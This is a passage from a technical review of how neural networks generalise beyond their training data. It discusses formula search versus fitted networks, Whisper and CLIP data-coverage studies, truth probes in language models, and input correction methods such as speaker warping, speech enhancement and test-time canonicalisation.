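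In the preprint's most detailed experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained models to predict sin(x² + y²) using 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, then tested them on points between 2.2 and 4 units away. A program that searches through formulas recovered the function exactly. Because the sine repeats, the training data covered an equivalent point with the same value for 56.3% of the test points. On these test points, the recovered formula had an error of about 10⁻¹⁶, while six ordinary networks had an average error of 4.43, even though the true value always lies between −1 and 1.

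Disagreement among the networks and distance from the training data were also misleading signs of unreliability. The networks disagreed more on the points whose answers the training data determined than on the others, and the determined points were farther from the training data on average. A system that abstains when its networks disagree, or on distant inputs, would therefore abstain more often on the questions that the data could answer.

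The setup of this experiment strongly favours the formula search. The search could use the sine, and the data were clean enough for the right formula to fit with an error of order 10⁻³³. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula. Its larger error on the training data would have shown that it was wrong here, but with noisy measurements even the right formula would not fit perfectly, so the error would be harder to interpret. The result also fits another of their arguments, that present systems are usually exact because a person supplied the right structure.

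Outside such small problems, the evidence is indirect. Rocha and colleagues cite a study of ARC by Li and colleagues. ARC is a set of visual puzzles that require finding a rule from a few examples. Networks trained to write a program for each puzzle did better when the solution required precise calculation or several combined concepts, while networks of the same design that predicted the answer directly did better on puzzles about loosely defined visual concepts. The first result agrees with the claim that exact execution helps with composition, but the second shows that fitted approximations can work better.

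Rocha and colleagues state that their criterion is not a theorem. It is close to a definition if "generalises" means giving exactly the right answer for every input, since a model that does so has to compute the right function. It is too strict if "generalises" means being accurate enough to be useful. Rocha and colleagues concede that GraIL, a network that infers missing facts in graphs it has never seen, generalises without being exact. The partial transfer that Kvinge and colleagues found is another example.

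It is also unclear how to apply the criterion to perception. Nobody can write down the process that generates photographs of cats or speech in a noisy street, so nobody can check whether a representation is structurally equivalent to it. The rule for combined systems is more useful for perception because it requires only a diagram of the system. It shows which changes an exact part handles, but not how badly a fitted part will fail on the other changes.

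The preprint lists results that would refute the criterion. One is a fitted network that exactly matches a process it cannot represent, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. This is nearly impossible for an approximation, and Rocha and colleagues say that high accuracy on a particular shifted test set would not count. A more practical test is whether accuracy outside the training data keeps improving with more data or parameters, without the gains shrinking to zero.

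## Does more varied training data remove the limit?

It is hard to measure whether accuracy outside the training data keeps improving as training sets grow, because a larger training set also changes what counts as outside. Suppose that 20% of a speech recogniser's test recordings come from unfamiliar conditions, and that it gets 50% of the words wrong in those and 10% wrong in the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. If more varied training data leave only 5% of the recordings unfamiliar, the overall rate falls to 12%, even if the error rates in familiar and unfamiliar conditions stay the same.

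More data can therefore help in two ways. It can reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs (coverage), or it can make a network better at handling the inputs that remain unfamiliar (transfer). Both can lower the average error rate, so we can't tell them apart from that rate alone.

### The argument from coverage

Seltzer set out the argument for coverage in his 2014 talk. If a network tolerates changes up to some size δ around each training example, adding training data makes it more likely that a new recording lies within δ of an example. He quoted a similar argument Brill made in 2002 about question-answering programs. With enough data, a program can match a new question to one it has already seen, so it has less need for complex reasoning.

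The argument doesn't establish how much data is enough. If n examples fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 32 times as many in five dimensions and about a million times in twenty. The examples also have to come from the right region. Adding another thousand hours of studio speech to a recogniser's training data hardly reduces the distance between speech recorded in a car and the nearest example.

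Seltzer thought that data would not solve the problem. He reported that error rates doubled in unfamiliar environments on Aurora 4, that they were still about twice as high for noisy speech as for clean speech, and that in meetings they were about twice as high for a distant microphone as for a close one. He added that some languages have too little recorded speech for a large training set, and that new devices and environments will always appear after training.

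### Whisper and web audio

Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, was a much larger test of the argument. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes Whisper's robustness to noise, accents and speaking styles to the size and diversity of its training data.

For *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours of recordings that already had transcripts on the internet. They wanted the sound to vary but not the quality of the transcripts, so they removed transcripts that another speech recogniser had apparently produced, which often lack commas or are entirely in capitals. They also checked that each transcript was in the language of its recording. After training a first model, they inspected the sources on which it made the most errors and discarded the bad ones.

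Whisper is a transformer whose encoder converts 30 seconds of sound into a series of representations and whose decoder writes the transcript from them, one piece of a word at a time. Radford and colleagues did not train it on the training data from any of the collections they tested it on. The table compares it with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that was trained on audiobooks and has the same error rate as Whisper on clean audiobook recordings.

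| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Newspaper sentences read aloud | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Volunteers' own recordings (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Interviews in African American regional speech (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Telephone conversations (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
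| Meetings, headset microphones (AMI) | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 sets, without clean audiobooks | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Equal accuracy on audiobooks is evidently weak evidence of equal accuracy elsewhere. The comparison slightly favours Whisper because its decoder also learns which words tend to follow which, whereas this version of wav2vec 2.0 ran without a language model.

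Whisper makes about half as many errors as the audiobook network on both telephone speech and newspaper sentences, so its relative improvement is no greater on telephone speech. Telephone speech also remains difficult, as Whisper's results on customer calls in *Responsible ASR* showed.

The gap between microphones has not closed either. Whisper's error rate in meetings is 2.2 times as high with the distant microphone as with headsets, close to the factor of two that Seltzer reported eight years earlier. Whisper makes about half as many errors as the audiobook network in both conditions, but its relative gap is no narrower than that network's factor of 1.8. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because echoes and other voices obscure some of the speech that a distant microphone picks up.

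### Amount and variety

Radford and colleagues also trained medium-sized models on smaller samples of the same data. The average error rate on English test sets fell quickly at first and then levelled off:

| Hours of training data | 3,405 | 6,811 | 13,621 | 27,243 | 54,486 | 681,070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average WER | 30.5% | 19.6% | 14.4% | 12.3% | 10.9% | 9.9% |

The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 and lowered the error rate by only one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained too briefly to benefit from all the data, that more data may no longer help much, or that the error rates may be close to what people achieve. On 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers were only a fraction of a percentage point better than the best Whisper model.

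If the samples kept roughly the same mixture of sources, this experiment changed the amount of data more than its variety. The network trained on the smallest sample of the varied web audio had about as high an error rate as the audiobook network, so variety didn't make up for a shortage of data. The curve flattens at the end, which suggests that adding more of the same mixture would help little, but the experiment doesn't show how much new kinds of recordings would help.

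Radford and colleagues tested Whisper in noise against 14 other models trained wholly or partly on audiobooks. Many of these outperformed Whisper when the noise was faint, but Whisper outperformed all of them in the noise of a crowded pub at a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 dB. Whisper's training data probably include many recordings with voices in the background, so this result could reflect training on similar noise as well as transfer to unfamiliar noise. OpenAI has not published the data, so outside researchers cannot check which noises were unfamiliar.

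*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested several recognisers in 114 scenarios, including accents, meetings, echoes, added noise, filtering, sound effects and deliberate attacks, but had no separate category for children's speech. Whisper was the most robust on average, ahead of a newer model, Canary. Larger models tended to be more robust than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had trained on far more data. For some kinds of distortion, however, smaller models with less training data did better. Hours of training data alone therefore don't determine robustness. The added environmental noise was fairly mild, at 10 to 40 dB.

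### Robustness without invariance

*Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) found that Whisper's deeper layers contain a lot of information about background noise. They should contain little if Whisper were robust for the reason that Yu and colleagues gave in 2013. Gong, Khurana and colleagues played 50 kinds of everyday sound to Whisper without changing its weights, and trained a linear probe on each layer of the encoder to identify the sound. The probes did worse in the deeper layers of other recognisers, but they still did well on Whisper's deepest layer. A simple classifier on that layer identified 87.0% of the sounds correctly, close to the 88.8% of AST, a network designed for recognising sounds.

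Across the recognisers they tested, those that kept more information about background sounds also coped better with noise. Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper first identifies the noise and then interprets the speech accordingly. In symbols, if z stands for the type of noise,

p(words | sound) = Σ_z p(words | sound, z) p(z | sound)

A small example shows why this can work better than discarding the noise. Suppose that some measurement is 1 for one word and 3 for another, and that a humming refrigerator adds 2. A reading of 3 could then be the second word in a quiet room or the first word next to the refrigerator. A network can't distinguish these cases if its early layers have discarded the hum. If its intermediate representations still include the hum, later layers can subtract 2, which makes the final answer invariant to the refrigerator.

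Researchers had already used this idea deliberately. In a 2014 talk, Seltzer described noise-aware training, which gives the network an estimate of the noise as an additional input. Mantena and colleagues similarly used a learned bandwidth vector to indicate missing frequencies. Whisper received no such information but, if Gong and colleagues are right, learned to infer the noise from the audio.

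They also compared the 50 sounds by measuring how much Whisper's error rate rose when each went from a hundredth of the speech's power to ten times its power. The error rate tended to rise less for sounds that a probe could identify more easily. Few sounds were both hard to identify and harmless, but some were easy to identify and still harmful, presumably because they masked the speech. This pattern suggests that the mechanism has its own limit, since a network that adjusts to the type of noise it detects cannot adjust to an unfamiliar type.

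The evidence that Whisper uses the noise information is only a correlation. The probing experiments used sounds without speech, so they don't show how much of this information remains when someone is talking. Whisper's training could also explain why the encoder represents such sounds. Radford and colleagues included segments without speech and trained the model to mark them, which requires telling speech from other sounds. A stronger test would erase the information about noise type from the encoder's output and check whether the decoder then makes more errors on noisy speech.

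Gong and colleagues still recommend encouraging invariance when training data are scarce. But their result shows that a recogniser can be robust without noise-invariant representations, as long as noise doesn't change the transcript.

### CLIP and the sketches

The experiments on images are more informative because researchers could control the training data. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from pictures and their captions on the web. Its image network and text network learn to give matching pictures and captions similar representations. To classify a new picture, CLIP picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", fits best. It performed unusually well on test sets where networks trained on ImageNet had done poorly, such as sets of black-and-white sketches.

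Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. They used a measure called effective robustness, which allows for the fact that better networks usually do better on every test:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained network that does equally well on ImageNet

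For example, ImageNet-trained networks typically lose 12 points on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP loses 6. If both start from the same accuracy, CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points.

One possible cause was that CLIP learns from language. To test this, Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained networks on the same pictures with either captions or ordinary class labels. The captions gave no additional robustness. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the type of loss and the number of images. For the number of images, they cited earlier experiments in which training on a random part of a data set lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. The remaining cause was the choice of training images.

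This leaves two explanations. Varied images might teach CLIP more general features, or the web might contain pictures like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the second explanation with LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. CLIP was more accurate on sketches that resembled pictures in LAION, recognising 35% of those with no close match and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. The researchers then removed every training picture that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet picture was, 8.3 million of 201 million in total. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ImageNet-trained network of comparable quality would reach about 14%.

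Near-duplicates therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage. But this procedure removed individual pictures, so the training data still contained other pictures in the same style. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed all renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, from CLIP's training data. They sorted 19,000 web images by hand into natural pictures, renditions and ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection. At least 6.4% of the pruned training set from the 2023 study turned out to be renditions. They then trained separate CLIP models on natural pictures, on a mixture of natural pictures and renditions, and on a random sample of web images, using 57 million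 images each time. They also removed wrongly sorted pictures from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, and hardly any on natural pictures, when it was trained without renditions. The effect may be slightly larger than the table shows, because the researchers set the classifier to be correct for about 98% of the pictures it labeled natural. The other 2% would be about a million images, so some renditions may have remained in the training data.

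The two studies are consistent if CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object. Training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs may be enough for it to recognise a sketch of a dog. It does much worse when the style is missing from the training data.

### Corruptions that are rare on the web

Removing a style from the training data requires training a new network, which is too expensive for the largest models. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) instead designed distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. The usual test adds blur, noise or compression artefacts to ImageNet pictures, but web collections already contain many pictures like these. The new distortions include rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, breaking it into bent vertical lines, and covering it with stickers. The task is to choose among 16 classes, so random guessing gives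 about 6% accuracy.

To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, Li and colleagues took one large network trained on two billion web images and trained it further on distorted ImageNet pictures.

| Distortion | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
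| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| No distortion | 99.8% | 99.2% |

On average, the distortions lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 57.2%, and further training raised it to 87.7%. About 70% of the loss was therefore due to unfamiliarity rather than missing information. In the 2013 narrowband speech test, training on examples of the distortion also removed most of the errors. Li and colleagues point out that some of the improvement may come from tricks that work only for these particular distortions.

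People found the pictures difficult too. Li and colleagues showed them to 19 volunteers for 2.5 seconds each. The best of the 58 networks did about as well as the best volunteer on the mosaics, lines and glitches, and much better on the other three distortions. A few years earlier, people had done far better than networks on unfamiliar distortions. The networks made different mistakes from people, so they probably rely on other cues, such as the background.

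This is the best evidence that large networks have become better at handling unfamiliar images, and haven't just been trained on more kinds of images. It doesn't establish that more varied data caused the improvement. The newer networks did much better than older ones trained on ImageNet, but they are also larger and have different designs. It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the distortions are. Li and colleagues argue that they are unfamiliar partly because networks do poorly on them, so the same poor performance can't also be evidence that networks do poorly on unfamiliar images. A separate comparison, using an image network's representations, did place the new distortions further from LAION than the older distortions.

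### True and false statements in language models

Language models train on so much text that few topics are entirely new to them, but they can still encounter unfamiliar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' representations still distinguish true statements from false ones when the wording changes. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They changed the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish.

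To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, they used perplexity, which is high when a model finds the words hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the statement. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For OLMo, whose training data are public, perplexity agreed well with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data.

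Haller and colleagues then trained classifiers on the model's representations of true and false statements. They trained and tested each classifier on statements altered in the same way, so a poor score can't be due to the classifier having seen only normal wording. The score was the probability that a classifier ranked a random true statement above a random false one, which is 50% for guessing. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and simple factual statements, the score was at least 96% with the original wording. It fell as typing errors and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable. The other models and question sets showed the same trend, though to very different degrees. The trend also held for questions that a model answered correctly in their normal form.

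Negation did not lower the scores. Translation lowered them more than other changes did, although it barely raised the perplexity. Perplexity therefore measures only part of what makes a statement difficult for these classifiers. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of the drop in scores, because a typing error can make a name unrecognisable and a translation program can change a statement's meaning. Haller and colleagues did not test how well people judge the altered statements.

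The largest Llama model was the least robust of all when the researchers trained classifiers on its representations. One possible explanation is that larger models have longer representations, so a classifier trained on the same number of statements fits misleading patterns more easily. When the researchers instead asked the Llama models whether a statement was true, the larger models were slightly more robust.

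Familiar topics were not reliably more robust than unfamiliar ones. Small changes greatly worsened results on some history questions with low perplexity but had little effect on electrical engineering questions, which had high perplexity. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that more training text does little for robustness. But perplexity doesn't measure how many different wordings of a fact were in the training data. The date of a battle may appear there thousands of times in nearly the same sentence. Testing the coverage argument would require counting the different wordings.

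For reasoning, Haller and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that language models did better on numerical problems when the training data contained more text like them. This agrees with the results for sketches, but it is a correlation in models that are several generations old. An experiment like the one with CLIP would remove one kind of problem from the training text and retrain the model.

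### Inputs that remain unfamiliar

Strong evidence suggests that a model's performance depends on what its training data covers. Adding renditions to CLIP's training data more than doubled its accuracy on renditions without increasing the total number of images. Radford and colleagues found a pattern in Whisper that fits the same explanation, with the error rate for a language halving for every 16-fold increase in training data for that language. Whisper did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than this pattern predicts. Radford and colleagues suggest that these languages may benefit less from training data in other languages because they are distantly related to most of them, though the way Whisper splits text into tokens could also be responsible.

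CLIP still classified 17.8% of renditions correctly without having trained on them, which is far above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues gradually added renditions to training sets with different numbers of natural pictures. Networks trained on more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Networks evidently learn features from natural pictures that also help with drawings, although a few renditions helped more than many additional photographs.

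But this transfer did not catch up with coverage as the training set grew. On most rendition tests, CLIP trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as CLIP trained on the same number of random web images, and this ratio held from 4 million to 57 million training images. Current models train on billions of images, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

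## Can the input be corrected before the network sees it?

Some inputs will differ from the training data no matter how large the training set is, so engineers have also looked for ways to compensate at test time. One way is to keep the trained network fixed and change the input to resemble the training data. Speech engineers did this for years before deep networks, mainly to reduce differences between speakers.

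### Fitting the input to a speaker

The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal cords to the lips, amplifies certain frequencies, called resonances. These distinguish one vowel from another. A shorter tract has higher resonances. If the tract were a simple tube of length L, its lowest resonance would be at c/(4L), where c is the speed of sound. This is about 500 Hz for a 17 cm tract and 610 Hz for a 14 cm tract, so the same vowel excites different filters when speakers' tracts differ in length.

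Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) stretches or compresses the frequency axis to compensate for differences in speakers' vocal tract length. In *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) allowed 20 warp factors between 0.8 and 1.18. For each speaker in a test call, they ran the recogniser with all 20 factors and kept the one with the highest total log probability. They also warped the training speech.

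A more flexible correction replaces every frame x with

Mx + c

where M is a matrix and c a vector, both fitted to one speaker. With 39 numbers per frame, that makes 39 × 39 + 39 = 1,560 values to fit. No correct transcript is available at test time, so the recogniser's own output has to serve. The recogniser transcribes the speech, an optimiser adjusts M and c to make this transcript more probable, and the recogniser transcribes the corrected speech again. Seide and colleagues repeated this four times. For a network, they fitted M and c by backpropagation and left the network's weights unchanged.

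Yu and colleagues used these results in 2013 as evidence that deep networks learn to ignore speaker differences. The table shows word error rates on Switchboard, with the relative change from the row above in brackets.

| Correction | GMM | Network with 1 hidden layer | Network with 7 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 24.2% | 17.1% |
| Frequency warping | 21.5% (−9%) | 22.5% (−7%) | 16.8% (−2%) |
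| Warping and affine transform | 20.4% (−5%) | 21.5% (−4%) | 16.4% (−2%) |

### Why the gain shrinks

If a network is invariant to all the available warps, correcting the input with any of them can neither help nor harm. The benefit of warping therefore roughly measures how sensitive the network still is to vocal tract length. By this measure, the seven-layer network is much less sensitive than the one-layer network.

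The deep network is not fully invariant, though. When Seide and colleagues used the warp factors that the GMM had selected, the network's error rate went back to 17.1%. They concluded that it was sensitive to small inconsistencies in the factors. An exactly invariant network would have given the same result with either set of factors, although the 0.3-point difference could partly be chance.

The Switchboard test also flatters the network, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in other recordings in the training data. Seide and colleagues had a second test set, of calls from the Fisher collection, with no such overlap. For an improved version of the seven-layer network, the two test sets gave different results:

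| Correction | Switchboard (most speakers in training data) | Fisher (no speakers in training data) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Frequency warping | 16.1% | 17.6% |
| Warping and affine transform | 15.5% | 16.9% |

Warping gave no improvement on the set of mostly familiar speakers and a 5% improvement on the set of new ones. The two sets also differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if the network had learned part of its invariance from particular voices.

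Neither result rules out a larger gain from correcting variation that is absent from the training data. The network could learn to ignore vocal tract length because its 309 hours of training speech contain many different lengths. A network trained only on men's voices would have had less chance to learn this, and warping women's voices into the familiar range could help it much more.

### Cleaning noisy speech

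A program can estimate the noise in an input and remove it, but Seltzer reported in 2014 that this did not help deep networks. In his summary of earlier experiments, frequency warping improved results by less than 1%, while noise suppression and masking made them slightly worse.

Masking divides a recording into small cells of time and frequency and multiplies each by a number between 0 and 1. If S is the power of the speech in a cell and N the power of the noise, the ideal factor is roughly S/(S + N). The program has to estimate this factor from the noisy recording, and a small mistake can move the input further from clean speech than the noise did. Suppose S is 1 and N is 4, so the total is 5. The correct factor, 0.2, would restore the speech power of 1. If the program overestimates the noise as 4.9, the factor is 0.02 and the remaining power is 0.1. Recognisers usually work with the logarithm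 of the power, which is 0 for the clean speech, 1.6 for the noisy speech and −2.3 for the masked speech.

Such errors leave gaps and isolated specks of energy that ordinary noisy recordings do not contain, so a network with multi-condition training has learned to handle noise but not these distortions. The program computes the cleaned signal from the noisy one, so it cannot add information about the words beyond what it learned from its own training data. Seltzer also warned that removing too much variability from the data may make a network generalise less well.

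He considered beamforming the most successful kind of separate preprocessing. It aligns the signals from several microphones on the speaker, then combines them. With four microphones and independent noise at each, adding the aligned signals multiplies the speech power by 16 and the noise power by only 4. Unlike masking, beamforming uses information that a single recording lacks, and adding the signals creates no gaps.

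### Noise and artifacts

*How Bad Are Artifacts?* (2022) tested whether the new distortions, rather than leftover noise, make recognition worse. It split an enhancement program's error into a weighted sum of the original speech and noise, and a remainder, the artifact, that no such sum can produce. Scaling the two parts separately showed that artifacts were the main cause.

This suggests a simple remedy, which *Lightweight Front-end Enhancement for Robust ASR via Frame Resampling and Sub-Band Pruning* (2025) applies to Whisper. It mixes some of the noisy recording back in:

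result = ω × noisy + (1 − ω) × enhanced

Suppose the noisy signal is s + n and the enhanced one is s + 0.2n + a, where a is the artifact. Mixing the two with ω = 0.5 gives s + 0.6n + 0.5a, which has three times the noise of the enhanced signal and half the artifact. This can be a good trade-off for a network trained on noise but not on artifacts.

One could instead train the recogniser on artifacts. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024) argues that this is difficult because artifacts are so diverse. Large training sets don't seem to solve the problem. *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?* (2023) found that artifacts severely harmed even recognisers built on models trained on huge amounts of speech and noise. When the researchers trained the enhancement program together with the recogniser, the program produced fewer artifacts but left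 in more noise, and recognition improved.

Seltzer had described joint training of this kind as resource-intensive and unlikely to bring large gains, but a recent result for children's speech is more encouraging. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) replaces Whisper's fixed frequency analysis with an adjustable one and trains it together with Whisper. The error rate was 11.1%, compared with 17.4% for a Whisper model fine-tuned on children's speech with the fixed analysis. The adjustable version amplifies quiet passages, which sometimes made the fixed version produce repetitive loops. But the method needs transcribed children's speech, so it can't correct a mismatch that first appears at test time.

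### Enhancement before large recognisers

Enhancement programs have improved greatly since 2014, but so have recognisers. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) used four recognisers to transcribe 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, with and without a widely used enhancement program, MetricGAN+. They tested the original recordings and nine versions with added noise. Enhancement increased the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and version, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The table shows the results for hospital background noise at 10 dB.

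| Recogniser | Noisy | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% |

Enhancement added 1.3 to 3.2 points even without added noise, so the processing itself does some damage. The largest increases, 34.9 points for Whisper and 46.6 for Gemini, came with strong white noise. The enhancement program is also a trained network, and white noise may lie outside its training range. The study, a company's technical report, tested only one enhancement program, so it doesn't show that all enhancement is harmful.

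Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, obtained a similar result with SAM-Audio, a newer and more general program for separating sounds. On English recordings with added noise, SAM-Audio brought the signal closer to the clean original in 72% of cases, but the error rate of a small Whisper model rose from 10.5% to 21.7%. On Bengali videos, the error rate of Whisper large-v3 rose from 65.8% to 77.4%. That model also had an error rate of 119% on the unprocessed English recordings (the rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors). A failure of that size suggests a problem with the set-up, so its English results are weak evidence about enhancement. Islam and colleagues say their experiments do not establish the cause of the harm.

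Better enhancement programs can help. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (2026) compared several on speech with noise between −7.5 and 17.5 dB. All improved the standard measures of signal quality, but only one, MossFormerGAN-SE, lowered Whisper's overall error rate. As the researchers strengthened the correction, wav2vec 2.0 improved sharply and then levelled off, while Whisper did best with a weaker correction. In *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026), one enhancement program sometimes raised a recogniser's error rate, while a stronger one consistently lowered it.

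The benefit also depends on what the recogniser has already learned. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) covers speakers whose illness or injury affects their articulation. Enhancement could help the original Whisper, but generally brought no further improvement once Whisper had trained on such speech. Frequency warping showed the same pattern in 2011, helping most where the network had learned least.

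### Noise and speaker information as extra input

Instead of removing the variation, engineers can describe it to the network. Seltzer, Yu and Wang (2013), in *An Investigation of Deep Neural Networks for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, tested noise-aware training, which does this for noise. If v is the speech input and n the noise estimate, the totals in the first layer become

Wv + Un + b

where U is an additional table of learned weights. The term Un works like a bias that changes with the noise. The speech itself stays intact, so a poor estimate does not destroy information as a poor mask does. According to the book chapter *Summary and Future Directions*, this lowered the error rate on Aurora 4 from 13.4% to 12.4%.

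Saon, Soltau and colleagues (2013), in *Speaker adaptation of neural network acoustic models using i-vectors*, did the same for speakers. They attached an i-vector, a short list of numbers that summarises a person's voice, to every frame of that person's speech. The chapter reports that the error rate on Switchboard fell from 14.1% to 12.4%, a relative gain of 12% and much more than the deep network gained from warping. Even masking became useful when applied this way. Narayanan and Wang (2014), in *Joint Noise Adaptive Training for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, used it to estimate the speech and the noise, and passed both estimates to the network as extra inputs. Their system made 10.5% fewer errors on Aurora 4 than the best previously published system.

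However, the network has to learn from training examples how to use the description, and what it learns may fail when the noise is louder than in training. To recover the logarithm of the speech power from that of the noisy signal, a network has to subtract ln(1 + N/S). This is 0.01 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, 0.10 at 10 dB and 0.69 at 0 dB. Suppose the network learns this curve perfectly between 10 and 20 dB and then, like the ReLU networks that Xu and colleagues studied, continues in a straight line. At 0 dB it will subtract only 0.30, less than half of what it should, even if the noise estimate is accurate.

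A kind of noise absent from training causes a different problem. If some entry of n is always 0 in training, the classification loss never changes the weights attached to it, because the update for each weight is proportional to its input. These weights keep their random starting values, so a nonzero entry at test time adds a meaningless shift to the first layer.

Some descriptions do carry over to new noises. *Environmental Noise Embeddings For Robust Speech Recognition* (2016) trains a separate network to identify the acoustic environment and passes the output of one of its hidden layers to the recogniser. This method outperformed multi-condition training, noise-aware training and i-vectors on both familiar and unseen noises. A plausible reason is that the hidden layer describes a new noise by its resemblance to known ones, which keeps the description within the range the recogniser has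 learned to use. This would help only to the extent that the new noise actually resembles the known ones.

The description may also be out of date. Arsikere and Garimella point out in *Robust online i-vectors for unsupervised adaptation of DNN acoustic models* that the person using a voice assistant can change frequently and unpredictably. An i-vector computed from the last few sentences may then describe the wrong person.

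### Searching for a familiar version of an image

Frequency warping tries out several versions of the input and keeps the most probable one. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, apply this idea to images. Their method, FoCAL, generates transformed versions of a picture, scores how unusual each one looks, and passes the most typical version to an unchanged classifier. In symbols, it chooses the transformation

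t* = the t that minimises E(t(x))

where the energy E is low for typical images. Two large models supply the energy. One part comes from CLIP and is low when the picture strongly resembles one of a list of named categories. The other comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. FoCAL adds noise to the candidate and measures how accurately the generator predicts that noise, which it does better for familiar kinds of image.

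The search produces invariance even though neither the classifier nor the energy is invariant. For example, a photograph has eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Starting from any of them, the search compares the same eight candidates in a different order, so it selects the same one unless there is a tie. Like built-in invariance, this works only if each transformation can be undone.

Singhal and colleagues stress that an invariant answer can still be wrong, because the method could map all eight rotations of an image to the same wrong version. For good accuracy, at least one candidate has to resemble the training data, the energy has to rank it above the unfamiliar ones, and the classifier has to work best on familiar images. The method also fails on an upside-down 6, because the image looks like a typical 6 in one orientation and a typical 9 in the other.

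FoCAL raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 9.9 percentage points on images with shifted colours and 4.1 points on images with altered contrast. On rotated images, it matched or beat a method trained specifically to turn images upright. In a small experiment with rotated CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network reached 72.0% accuracy with rotation augmentation alone, 72.1% with FoCAL alone and 73.2% with both, so adding FoCAL to augmentation helped only a little.

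The largest gain was for objects seen from unusual angles. A generator, TRELLIS, built a three-dimensional model from one picture and rendered it from other directions. On the worst viewpoints, accuracy rose from 12% to 62%. Part of the gain comes from how Singhal and colleagues chose these viewpoints. They picked the ones where the classifier gave the correct class a low probability, so almost any other view would probably have done better. The generator also has to fill in the sides of the object that the picture doesn't show, so invariance is no longer guaranteed.

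The search is slow because each candidate requires transforming the input and scoring the result, and transformations with several dimensions typically need 50 to 100 candidates. Someone also has to choose the type of transformation in advance, since a search over rotations will not correct a strange colour. Singhal and colleagues leave automating this choice to future work.

### When a correction can work

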